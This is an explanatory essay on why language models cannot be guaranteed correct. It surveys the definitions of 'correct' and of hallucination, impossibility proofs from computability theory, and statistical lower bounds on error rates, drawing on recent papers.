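# Why Generative AI Cannot Be Guaranteed Correct, and What Can Be Promised Instead

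## What a guarantee of correctness would have to say

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. During pretraining, developers adjust the program's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of writing. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, none of that writing is labeled true or false, and the program is trained only on examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant by rewarding the kinds of answer they want, which makes those answers more probable. Many products also add tools, such as web search or a calculator, whose results the model can take in before it answers. Developers still use this approach. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, credits pretraining, reinforcement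 learning (training by reward) and alignment work, and lists browsing and computer use among the model's strengths.

Systems built this way sometimes make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported.

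A correctness guarantee is a justified promise that a system's outputs are correct. To be meaningful, it has to specify the inputs it covers, the conditions it depends on and the errors it allows. It also has to define "correct", a word researchers use in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "correct"

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, includes an example that separates them well. In December 2024, someone asks a chatbot when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The chatbot's training data end in September 2023, and it answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021.

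The answer is false as a statement about the world, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it is consistent with the training data, in which Tokyo was the latest host. Bang and colleagues therefore classify it as a failure of "factuality" rather than a hallucination, and treat the two as separate problems with separate remedies. Whether a source supports the answer depends on the source, since an encyclopedia article from 2022 would back it up and a newspaper from August 2024 would contradict it. A grader would accept the answer if the answer key dated from 2022 and had not been updated.

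An answer can also be true of the world but misreport the document it is supposed to draw on. In another example, Bang and colleagues give the model a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where, according to the document, they were held. "Paris" would be such an answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) has a similar case, in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not.

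Some of this confusion comes from the history of the term "hallucination". Liu and colleagues recount that it entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean a false statement about the world only later, as models began to answer questions without a source document.

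Users don't care about consistency with the training data for its own sake, but it matters here because some of the best-known theorems rest on something close to it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe the framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024. It defines a "fact" as any statement that could turn up in the source from which developers drew the training text, and every other statement as a hallucination. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination, and an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework contains no semantic notion of truth. That is a reasonable simplification for a proof, but applying the conclusion to truth about the world requires a further argument.

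Graders make errors too. Bang and colleagues found wrong answers in the official answer key of TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Kalai and colleagues note that when one language model grades another's work, it may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. A perfect score would therefore show that the answers agree with the grader, which is only indirect evidence that they are true.

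Ground truth is whatever answer people count as correct when they train, test or analyse a system. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should declare three things about it: the reference world against which claims count as true or false, the part of that world available to the model, and the rule for choosing between conflicting sources. A guarantee should declare them too, because a system may be able to meet only one of "correct according to the documents supplied" and "correct as of today".

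### Six right answers out of ten

Suppose a system faces ten questions. It gives a definite answer to six, all of them right, and says "I don't know" to the other four. Declining in this way is abstention. Coverage is the share of questions that get a definite answer, here 60%. Soundness is the property that every definite answer is correct, whatever the coverage, so on this test the system is sound with 60% coverage. (A guarantee would have to extend that to questions nobody has asked yet, which no run of ten can do.)

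*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) defines the same ideas exactly for yes-or-no questions of the form "does x belong to the set A?" A system is sound if it says Yes only when x is in A and No only when x is outside A. It covers a set D of questions if it answers Yes or No to every question in D. Defining coverage as a set rather than a percentage is more useful to someone who wants to know whether their own question is covered. Imamura also points out that a system can easily be sound by abstaining on every question.

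If the same system has to answer all ten questions, it guesses at the remaining four and gets them wrong, so its coverage rises to 100% but it is no longer sound. It can still be calibrated, which means that its stated or implied probabilities agree with actual frequencies. If it attaches a probability of 60% to each of its ten answers, it is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%.

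Those ten identical probabilities don't help a user pick out the four wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant 60% to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A calibrated system also needs discrimination if it is to abstain when its answers are likely to be wrong.

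The scoring method also affects whether guessing looks better than abstaining. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60% for the cautious system. If it had guessed on the four unanswered questions and got one right, its accuracy would have risen to 70%, but it would also have given three false answers. Yona and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and attempted accuracy, which counts only the questions the system tried to answer. The cautious system's attempted accuracy is 100%, while the guessing system's is 70%. Most popular benchmarks report only the kind of score that favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the test-taker is.

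### Every question, most questions, each answer

Much of the argument over guarantees depends on whether they promise correct answers to every question, to most questions, or on average. A single wrong answer breaks a promise about every question, but a promise about most questions can hold even if the system would get infinitely many wrong. For example, suppose that a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the questions people ask are exactly n characters long, and that a system gets every question longer than 20 characters wrong. It would fail on infinitely many possible questions, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

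In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that in some settings any language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They prove that the probability of an error can still be made as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough training data of good enough quality, suitable algorithms and prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. That probability is measured over a particular mix of questions, and the proof does not cover training data drawn from a different mix than the questions users ask. The guarantee may therefore not carry over to a new group of users.

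An average can similarly hide poor accuracy on some requests. Suppose nine in ten requests concern well-known matters, which a system gets right 98% of the time, and the rest concern obscure ones, which it gets right 18% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A guarantee of 90% average accuracy, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee, would be true but would badly mislead anyone who asks mostly about obscure matters.

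The third choice is whether the system must always answer. Combining it with the other two gives the main types of promise.

| Type of guarantee | Questions it covers | Free to abstain? | Errors it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total correctness | Every question | No | None | Nothing |
| Soundness | Every question | Yes | None among definite answers | How many questions get an answer |
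| Soundness with stated coverage | Every question, with definite answers promised on a named set | Only outside the set | None among definite answers | What happens to questions outside the set |
| Marginal error rate | A stated mix of questions | No | Up to a stated share, on average | Which answers are wrong, and for whom |
| Selective error rate | Those questions in a stated mix that the system answers | Yes | Up to a stated share of definite answers, on average | Which answers are wrong, and how many questions get one |
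| Calibration | Answers that carry a probability, over a stated mix | Either | Any number, if the probabilities match the frequencies | How often the system is wrong |

The rows cannot simply be ranked from strongest to weakest. Total correctness implies soundness, but a sound system that answers almost nothing may be less useful than one that answers everything with a 2% error rate. Each row also needs one of the four meanings of "correct" to be a definite promise.

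### Inevitable or not

The best-known disagreement in this area appears to be a direct contradiction. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever the architecture, training method or prompt. In a post, OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and replies, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." In the paper behind the post, Kalai and colleagues cite Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli and argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that avoids hallucinations by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

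The two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues assume a function f that gives exactly one correct output, f(s), for every input string s. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) on some string. They use a diagonal argument, which constructs an f that the model fails to match, to show that no fixed training procedure can produce a match on every string for every possible f. Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as a failure because it differs from f(s). In the table's terms, they have ruled out a guarantee of total correctness that holds for every possible ground truth.

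Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response. Their database-and-calculator system gives only correct answers, but it covers a small, stated set of questions. They do not claim total correctness, and OpenAI's post says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for base models, tied to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

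The two positions are closer still in the later pages of *Hallucination is Inevitable*, where Xu and colleagues grant that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not apply to a system with outside help such as a database. They maintain that a model trained only on examples will be wrong in some possible world once it answers a question it has not seen. Imamura offers perhaps the tidiest way to relate the two positions: in rich enough formal domains, a system that must always answer will sometimes be wrong, and if it is allowed to abstain, the problem becomes how much it can cover while staying sound.

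Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that the 2024 proof does not capture what people mean by hallucination, because "I don't know" should not count as a wrong answer and most questions have many acceptable answers. He still thinks hallucination is inevitable, because a useful system has to generalise from past cases to new ones, and nothing ensures that the new ones will resemble the old. He does not think a system should avoid the problem by abstaining on everything outside its memory, since a machine that has learned that 1+1=2 and that x*2=x+x ought to be able to work out 1*2.

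Practical critics make much the same point with numbers. OpenAI's post compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who objected to the abstentions: "Nobody would use something that did that". The newer model was also wrong on more than half of the 48% of questions it did answer, so even heavy abstention left it far from sound.

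Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and can tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as published methods typically do. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They conjecture that models may never separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and they propose instead to redefine hallucinations as confident errors, which would exclude suitably hedged guesses. A system could then hedge as well as answer or abstain. It would still sometimes be confident and wrong, and they call these cases "honest mistakes".

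Because so many definitions are in use, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same work. A library guide from the Illinois Institute of Technology lists *Why Language Models Hallucinate* among its references and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable.

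## Proofs from computability theory

The impossibility theorem of Xu and colleagues comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. In the 1930s, several mathematicians independently defined what a mechanical procedure can do, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts. The best-known definition is Alan Turing's, in which a Turing machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A yes-or-no problem is computable, or decidable, if some program always stops with the right answer, and undecidable if no program does.

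### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries, mathematicians could not determine whether such a program would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it never will.

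Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem for every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". Either way, H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

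It follows that any computer system required to answer yes or no to every question of an undecidable kind must sometimes be wrong. Imamura treats this as a standard background fact. A system that was always right would be the program that Turing showed to be impossible. The errors must also be infinite in number, because a programmer could fix a finite number with a list of corrections. This holds however the system works inside. Suzuki and colleagues note that any language model that always gives the same output for the same input counts as a program in this sense, whatever its training data, algorithms or hardware.

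These proofs do not make the typical case hard. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested several models on 2,328 programs from a 2025 software verification competition, asking whether each program stops on all inputs. The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct "it stops" earns two points, a correct "it can run forever" earns one if it comes with a valid proof, and "unknown" earns none. A wrong "it can run forever" loses 16 points, and a wrong "it stops" loses 32.

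The researchers drew ten answers per program and kept the verdict only if all the definite answers agreed, counting disagreement as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, enough for second and third place behind the winning specialist tool, and GPT-5's result was "unknown" on only 3% of the programs. The older GPT-4o scored −5,145 when it answered once and 546 under the agreement rule. Every program in the set has a known answer, so the test excludes programs that nobody has been able to settle. The models were also better at giving verdicts than at proving them. An automatic checker accepted the proof for only about 41% of GPT-5's correct "it can run forever" verdicts.

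### Building a ground truth that the models miss

No program can answer every case of the halting problem correctly. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can also fail on a problem that some other program would answer correctly in every case.

The proof is set in a "formal world", where all possible finite strings of text are listed as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the ground truth f assigns exactly one correct output to each string. A model trains on pairs such as "Earth orbits around the Sun" and "true". Each new pair can change the model, so it has one state before training, another after one example, and so on. Training may use any finite number of examples and take any finite time, but the model must always finish its answer.

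The proof next combines the states of all the models into a single list. The models can be any collection that a program could list one by one, such as A, B, C and so on. Alternating between models gives every state of every model a place in the list: A untrained, B untrained, A after one example, C untrained, B after one example, A after two examples, and so on.

The last step is to choose f. Suppose the first three strings are questions whose answers are whole numbers, and the first three states answer them as follows.

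| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, untrained | **4** | 8 | 2 |
| Model B, untrained | 5 | **7** | 2 |
| Model A, after one example | 5 | 8 | **1** |
| f for Theorem 1 (diagonal plus one) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| f for Theorem 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The first version of f is made by adding one to each number on the diagonal (4, 7, 1). Each state is then right on two of the strings and wrong on one. If the table continues forever in both directions, the first state is wrong on the first string, the second on the second, and so on, so every state is wrong on at least one string. This technique, called diagonalisation, goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Turing's program D is another use of it.

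The construction isn't circular, even though the models train on f and f depends on the models. In the third row, Model A has seen and learned one example, that the answer to s₀ is 5. A state trained on two examples comes later in the list, after the first two values of f have been set. The function f is also computable, because its value on any string can be found by running the matching state on that string and adding one.

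Theorem 1 generalizes this to any collection of models that a program can list. For each such collection, there is a computable f that every state of every model gets wrong on at least one input. Xu and colleagues point out that all models whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length belong to such a collection, and they count all existing language models among them.

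Theorem 2 strengthens "at least once" to "infinitely often". Each value of f must now differ from the answers of all the states down to the diagonal, so the last row of the table gives one more than the largest of those answers. The untrained Model A is therefore wrong on every string, the untrained Model B is wrong from s₁ onwards, and every other state is wrong from its own place in the list onwards.

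Theorem 3 drops the condition about lists by taking one model at a time. For every computable model, there is a computable f on which all the model's states are wrong infinitely often. No single computable f works for every model, because a program that computes f is itself a possible model and makes no errors on f. Suzuki and colleagues prove a version in which every possible model makes errors on a single ground truth, but for the same reason no program can compute that ground truth.

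Corollary 1 is that no model can prevent its own hallucinations. A model that checks its own work or reasons step by step before it answers is still one program, so Theorem 3 applies to it. Xu and colleagues make the same point about several models used together. Checking may remove many errors, but it can't remove all of them for every f.

### From the formal world to real questions

The theorem alone does not show that hallucination is inevitable in the real world. Xu and colleagues argue that it does, because the formal world is part of the real world. But the theorem shows only that the model gets some f wrong, while a user cares about one particular f, the one that gives the right answers to the questions people actually ask. In the table, the right answer to s₀ is 5 only because Model A answered 4, and nobody has a reason to ask a question whose right answer depends on a model's mistake.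 To support the claim about the real world, someone would have to show that models must also get some real questions wrong.

Theorem 4 of the paper comes closest, because it concerns putting things in order, as people do with film rankings, historical events or words in a dictionary. A model learns how every pair among the first 2n items compares, and then has to compare two new items. Xu and colleagues define the order so that the new items stand the opposite way round from the model's answer. But the earlier comparisons contain no information about how the new items compare, so any definite answer is a guess. A sensible person would say "I don't know", and the definition counts that as a hallucination. (The rule of one right answer per string is itself a strong assumption, since the truth of many sentences depends on who utters them and when.)

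An appendix to the paper contains a more hopeful theorem that gets much less attention. For any collection of computable functions that a program can list, there is a model that can learn each of them perfectly from a finite number of examples. The proofs exclude a universal learner, a model that could learn every computable function. If the right answers to some useful class of questions come from a known list of functions, these theorems do not rule out a model that learns those functions perfectly.

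Real models can also fail at tasks they could do in principle. Xu and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 to list every string of a given length using only the letters a and b, and told them not to reply with a script. None could list all 128 strings of length seven. The researchers connect this to a limit on computing time. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must eventually be unable to list them all. But that limit can't explain a failure at 128 short strings, and the researchers themselves note that the answer was far shorter than the text the models could handle. The theorems therefore don't explain this failure.

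The order of steps in the proof also explains why Xu and colleagues exempt models with outside help from Theorem 3. They choose the right answer to a string after the model's answer is fixed. If the model can look up the right answer first, f can no longer be defined to contradict the model's answer. Outside help works only as far as the source contains the right answer and the model uses it properly, which experiments have to test. It does not help with the halting problem, because a model with a calculator or a stored database is still a program, so Turing's argument applies to it.

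### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues prove that infinitely many errors can still have a tiny total probability, using a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and otherwise returns a blank. Given enough training data, it will already have stored almost every question that users send.

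The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call the second assumption strong and say it would be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. For any such distribution, some finite amount of data is enough, but knowing how much in advance also requires knowing a minimum share of questions shorter than each given length.

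The amount is enormous. Suppose that the alphabet has A characters and that nearly all questions are at most n characters long, so that there are fewer than K = Aⁿ⁺¹ questions of that length or less. To get the error probability below ε, except for an unlucky training sample that itself has a probability below ε, the proof asks for more than

(2K/ε) × ln(K/ε)

training examples, where all but a fraction ε/2 of the questions must be within the length limit. With 27 characters (the letters and a space), questions of up to 20 characters and an ε of 1%, that comes to about 10³⁴ examples.

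Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can avoid exponential growth in the data needed. They do not suggest that real models need anywhere near that much. A real model that answers new questions well must therefore be exploiting regularities in language and the world, and the theorem does not guarantee that those regularities will hold for the next question.

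Their reply refutes only the inference from "infinitely many errors" to "a practical problem". Diagonalisation does not explain a product's frequent mistakes, which they attribute to the data or the algorithm. But they have not shown that any product has a low error rate. They also concede that whether a very small probability of error is negligible depends on the application. A one-in-a-million error matters more in a drug dose than in a film recommendation.

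If a blank counts as "I don't know" rather than as an error, Rote Memorizer is sound, meaning that every definite answer it gives is acceptable under the assumptions of the proof. Its weakness is coverage, since it can't answer anything it has not seen.

### How much a sound system can cover

Turing's argument does not apply to a system that may abstain, because the system can decline the difficult cases. Imamura derives a limit on how many of those cases it can answer, using formal mathematics as the example. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough for a computer to check any proof. A sentence is a theorem if the theory proves it, and refutable if the theory proves its negation.

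According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, applies to every consistent theory that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Any such theory has sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove. Another theory may well prove those sentences, so they aren't unprovable in an absolute sense.

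Imamura shows that no program that always stops can answer Yes to every theorem and No to every refutable sentence, even if it abstains on the rest. For any system that answers the theorems and refutable sentences correctly, the set of sentences that get a Yes contains every theorem and no refutable sentence. Imamura calls such a set a separator. If the system is a program that always stops, the set is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given sentence belongs to it. But Raymond Smullyan and other logicians had already proved that theories of this kind have no decidable separator.

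That older result also follows from diagonalisation. In a rich enough theory, one can write a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "the system does not answer Yes to G". If the system answers Yes, a step-by-step trace of the program proves this within the theory, which refutes G, so the answer should have been No. If the system answers No or abstains, the theory can prove that too, which proves G, so the answer should have been Yes. A sound system must therefore abstain on G, even though G is a theorem. Adding the answer by hand doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected system is a new program with its own version of G.

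A program that may run forever can do better by going through all possible proofs one by one, answering Yes if it finds a proof of the sentence and No if it finds a disproof. It answers every theorem and every refutable sentence without error, but it never stops on the remaining sentences, and a waiting user cannot tell whether an answer is coming. With a time limit, the program abstains instead of running forever, but it also abstains on theorems whose proofs take too long to find.

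*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar trade-off in problems that can be worded in more than one way. One example is how to divide a patient's treatment between two drug infusions with different dosage rates so that it takes as little time as possible. If each problem has one fixed wording, some program gets them all right. A program that must answer whichever equivalent wording it receives will be wrong infinitely often. The paper also proves that a trustworthy program is possible if it can say "I don't know". The user sets a time limit, and the program either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or gives up. If the problem has a single solution, the program will always find it given a long enough limit.

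Bastounis and colleagues introduce the theorem with the paraphrases "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?", but their proof uses a much broader notion of wording, which includes computer programs that calculate the dosage rates to any precision the reader wants. They show how to write down questions on which a given AI fails, each no longer than the AI's own program plus about 3,300 characters. For a model with billions of parameters, a question near that limit would be too long for anyone to type. They add that shorter failures exist, but the result does not imply that ordinary rephrasing must lead a model into error.

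### Theories in which every question has a computable answer

These limits do not apply to some parts of mathematics. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, is complete and decidable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. So are Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, in their standard logical form. For each of these theories, some program answers every question correctly without ever abstaining. Imamura adds that the existence of such programs does not show whether a deployed language model will do the same.

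The program may also be far too slow. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that deciding statements of length n in Presburger arithmetic takes, in the worst case, at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is some positive constant. If c were 0.1, the hardest statements with 100 symbols would need at least 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Many statements are much easier, but a program that had to answer within a day would have to give up on some of the harder ones. In practice, users of a decidable theory can therefore face the same choice between errors and abstentions as users of an undecidable one.

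These proofs rule out total correctness in the table of guarantees. No program can achieve it if the questions include an undecidable kind, and no model that learns only from examples can achieve it for every possible ground truth. Imamura's theorem also rules out soundness with stated coverage in one case, where the named set includes all the theorems and all the refutable sentences of a theory strong enough for Gödel and Rosser's result. A developer could still promise soundness on a smaller named set, or soundness with no promise about coverage. The proofs don't affect the remaining rows, which concern how often a system errs on the questions people ask, because diagonalisation gives no way to estimate that.

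## Proofs from statistical learning theory

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from a limited sample, can give a minimum error rate for certain models on certain facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated model must sometimes invent facts that follow no pattern, even if everything in its training data is true.

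Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what a woman called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will report lunches that nobody ate. Kalai and Vempala call facts like what someone had for lunch arbitrary, because no rule would let a reader work them out. Other facts, such as 572 < 120523, are systematic, and a model that has learned the rule can get new cases right. The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts.

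### Estimating what the training data left out

The proof uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many facts the data lack. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. To see why, suppose that a bird chosen at random from the 100 had arrived last. Its species would have been new to the birdwatcher only if no other bird on the list belonged to it, which is true of 20 of the 100 birds.

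This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It is accurate for large samples. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate from a billion independent observations has a 99% chance of being within about 0.02 percentage points of the truth.

For a language model, the observations are statements of fact in the training data, and the singleton rate is the share of them that appear exactly once. The rate counts statements rather than people or topics. If eight sentences give Einstein's birthday and two more give the birthdays of two private individuals, the singleton rate is 20%, or two of the ten statements, although two of the three people appear only once.

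Now suppose that 20% of new documents will state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often statements occur in such documents, so it must give roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false. About 20% of what it writes will therefore be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, with at least 99% probability,

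hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a billion documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to only about 0.05 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunch might be one-offs, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it wrote about.

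The theorem assumes that each document states at most one fact, that documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the source contains no falsehoods. The most important assumption is regularity, meaning that after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Regularity fails for the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day, because a model could learn the habit. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions for less regular facts, but the bound weakens as the facts become more predictable.

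### Facts as whatever the source could contain

The "facts" in this theorem are the statements that the source could produce (the support of the document distribution), whether or not they are true of the world. Das and Srivastava add a regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. If the source has at most K facts and there are U unseen statements, then any particular unseen statement is a fact with a probability of at most K/U. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. With a million unseen statements for every fact, a model that innovates will almost certainly give some probability to a falsehood.

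This argument doesn't rely on calibration, so under these assumptions a model can't avoid hallucination just by becoming miscalibrated. It has to stop producing new statements altogether. Das and Srivastava tested simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of innovation closely tracked the rate of hallucination. However, their judges assessed only whether each new text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true.

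The assumptions are too strong for any field in which people can make informed guesses. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that these assumptions leave almost no probability for true new statements, which would make scientific discovery practically impossible for any learning method. Yet while the paper was being written, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

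Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements that are plausible given the training data but not settled by it. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier will average one discovery for every hallucination. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, using training sets with different singleton rates, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries. A high singleton rate thus indicates that much remains unseen, but whether a model's guesses about what is unseen are mostly false depends on the subject.

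### From judging a text to writing one

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result in their 2026 *Nature* article by comparing writing with an easier task, which they call "is it valid?" A judge sees a text and has to say whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every text a probability, and the judge can accept the texts whose probability is above some threshold. The theorem says that a model that would do badly as a judge must also make errors when it writes:

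err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors, while |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them. "I don't know" belongs to V.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate when half of the texts are valid ones from the pretraining distribution and half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
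- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability of the accepted texts under the model with their total probability under the pretraining distribution, and takes the difference.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

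The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up a share r of the pretraining distribution, and therefore r/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives all rejected texts, valid or not, a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

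It holds for any model, so four simple ones can illustrate it. Each is asked for one person's birthday and can name any of 365 dates or abstain. The pretraining distribution always gives the right date. There are two valid answers, the right date and abstaining, and 364 possible errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%.

| What the model does | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
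| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0% | None | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100.3% | 100% | None | 100% |

The model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound because that phrase never appears in the pretraining text, which makes the model badly miscalibrated. A model that always gives the same wrong date is just as miscalibrated. Miscalibration therefore makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee it.

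### A billion birthdays

To get a number for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that every question c has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, and that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. The training data contain N examples, some of which may be abstentions. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

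where sr is the singleton rate, leaving out abstentions, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose there are a billion training examples about birthdays, 20% of them are singletons, and δ is zero. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.55%. The third is (35 + 124.3)/31,623, or 0.50%. The error rate must therefore be at least 20% − 0.55% − 0.50%, or about 19%. With a million examples, the bound drops to about 8%, and with 100,000 it falls below zero and gives no information.

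The main step of the proof, like the diagonal proof, relies on the order of events. Training can't depend on answers missing from the data, so we can treat those answers as if they were picked after training finished. Xu and colleagues pick the answer that contradicts the model, while Kalai and colleagues pick it at random, which lets them calculate an error rate. On the missing answers, the judge should do no better on average than a coin flip. Twice the error rate they contribute is then about equal to the share of questions whose answers are missing, which the singleton rate estimates.

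The bound is also nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method that memorises every answer in the data and guesses the rest, and in the birthday example its error rate is at most about 20%. Their method also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. A calibrated model learns to abstain on a question as often as the writers did, but writers abstain when they don't know the answer, which has little to do with whether the model has seen it.

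The formula gives no useful minimum error rate for country capitals. Nearly every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the right-hand side is negative. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it sets only a minimum for errors, not a maximum.

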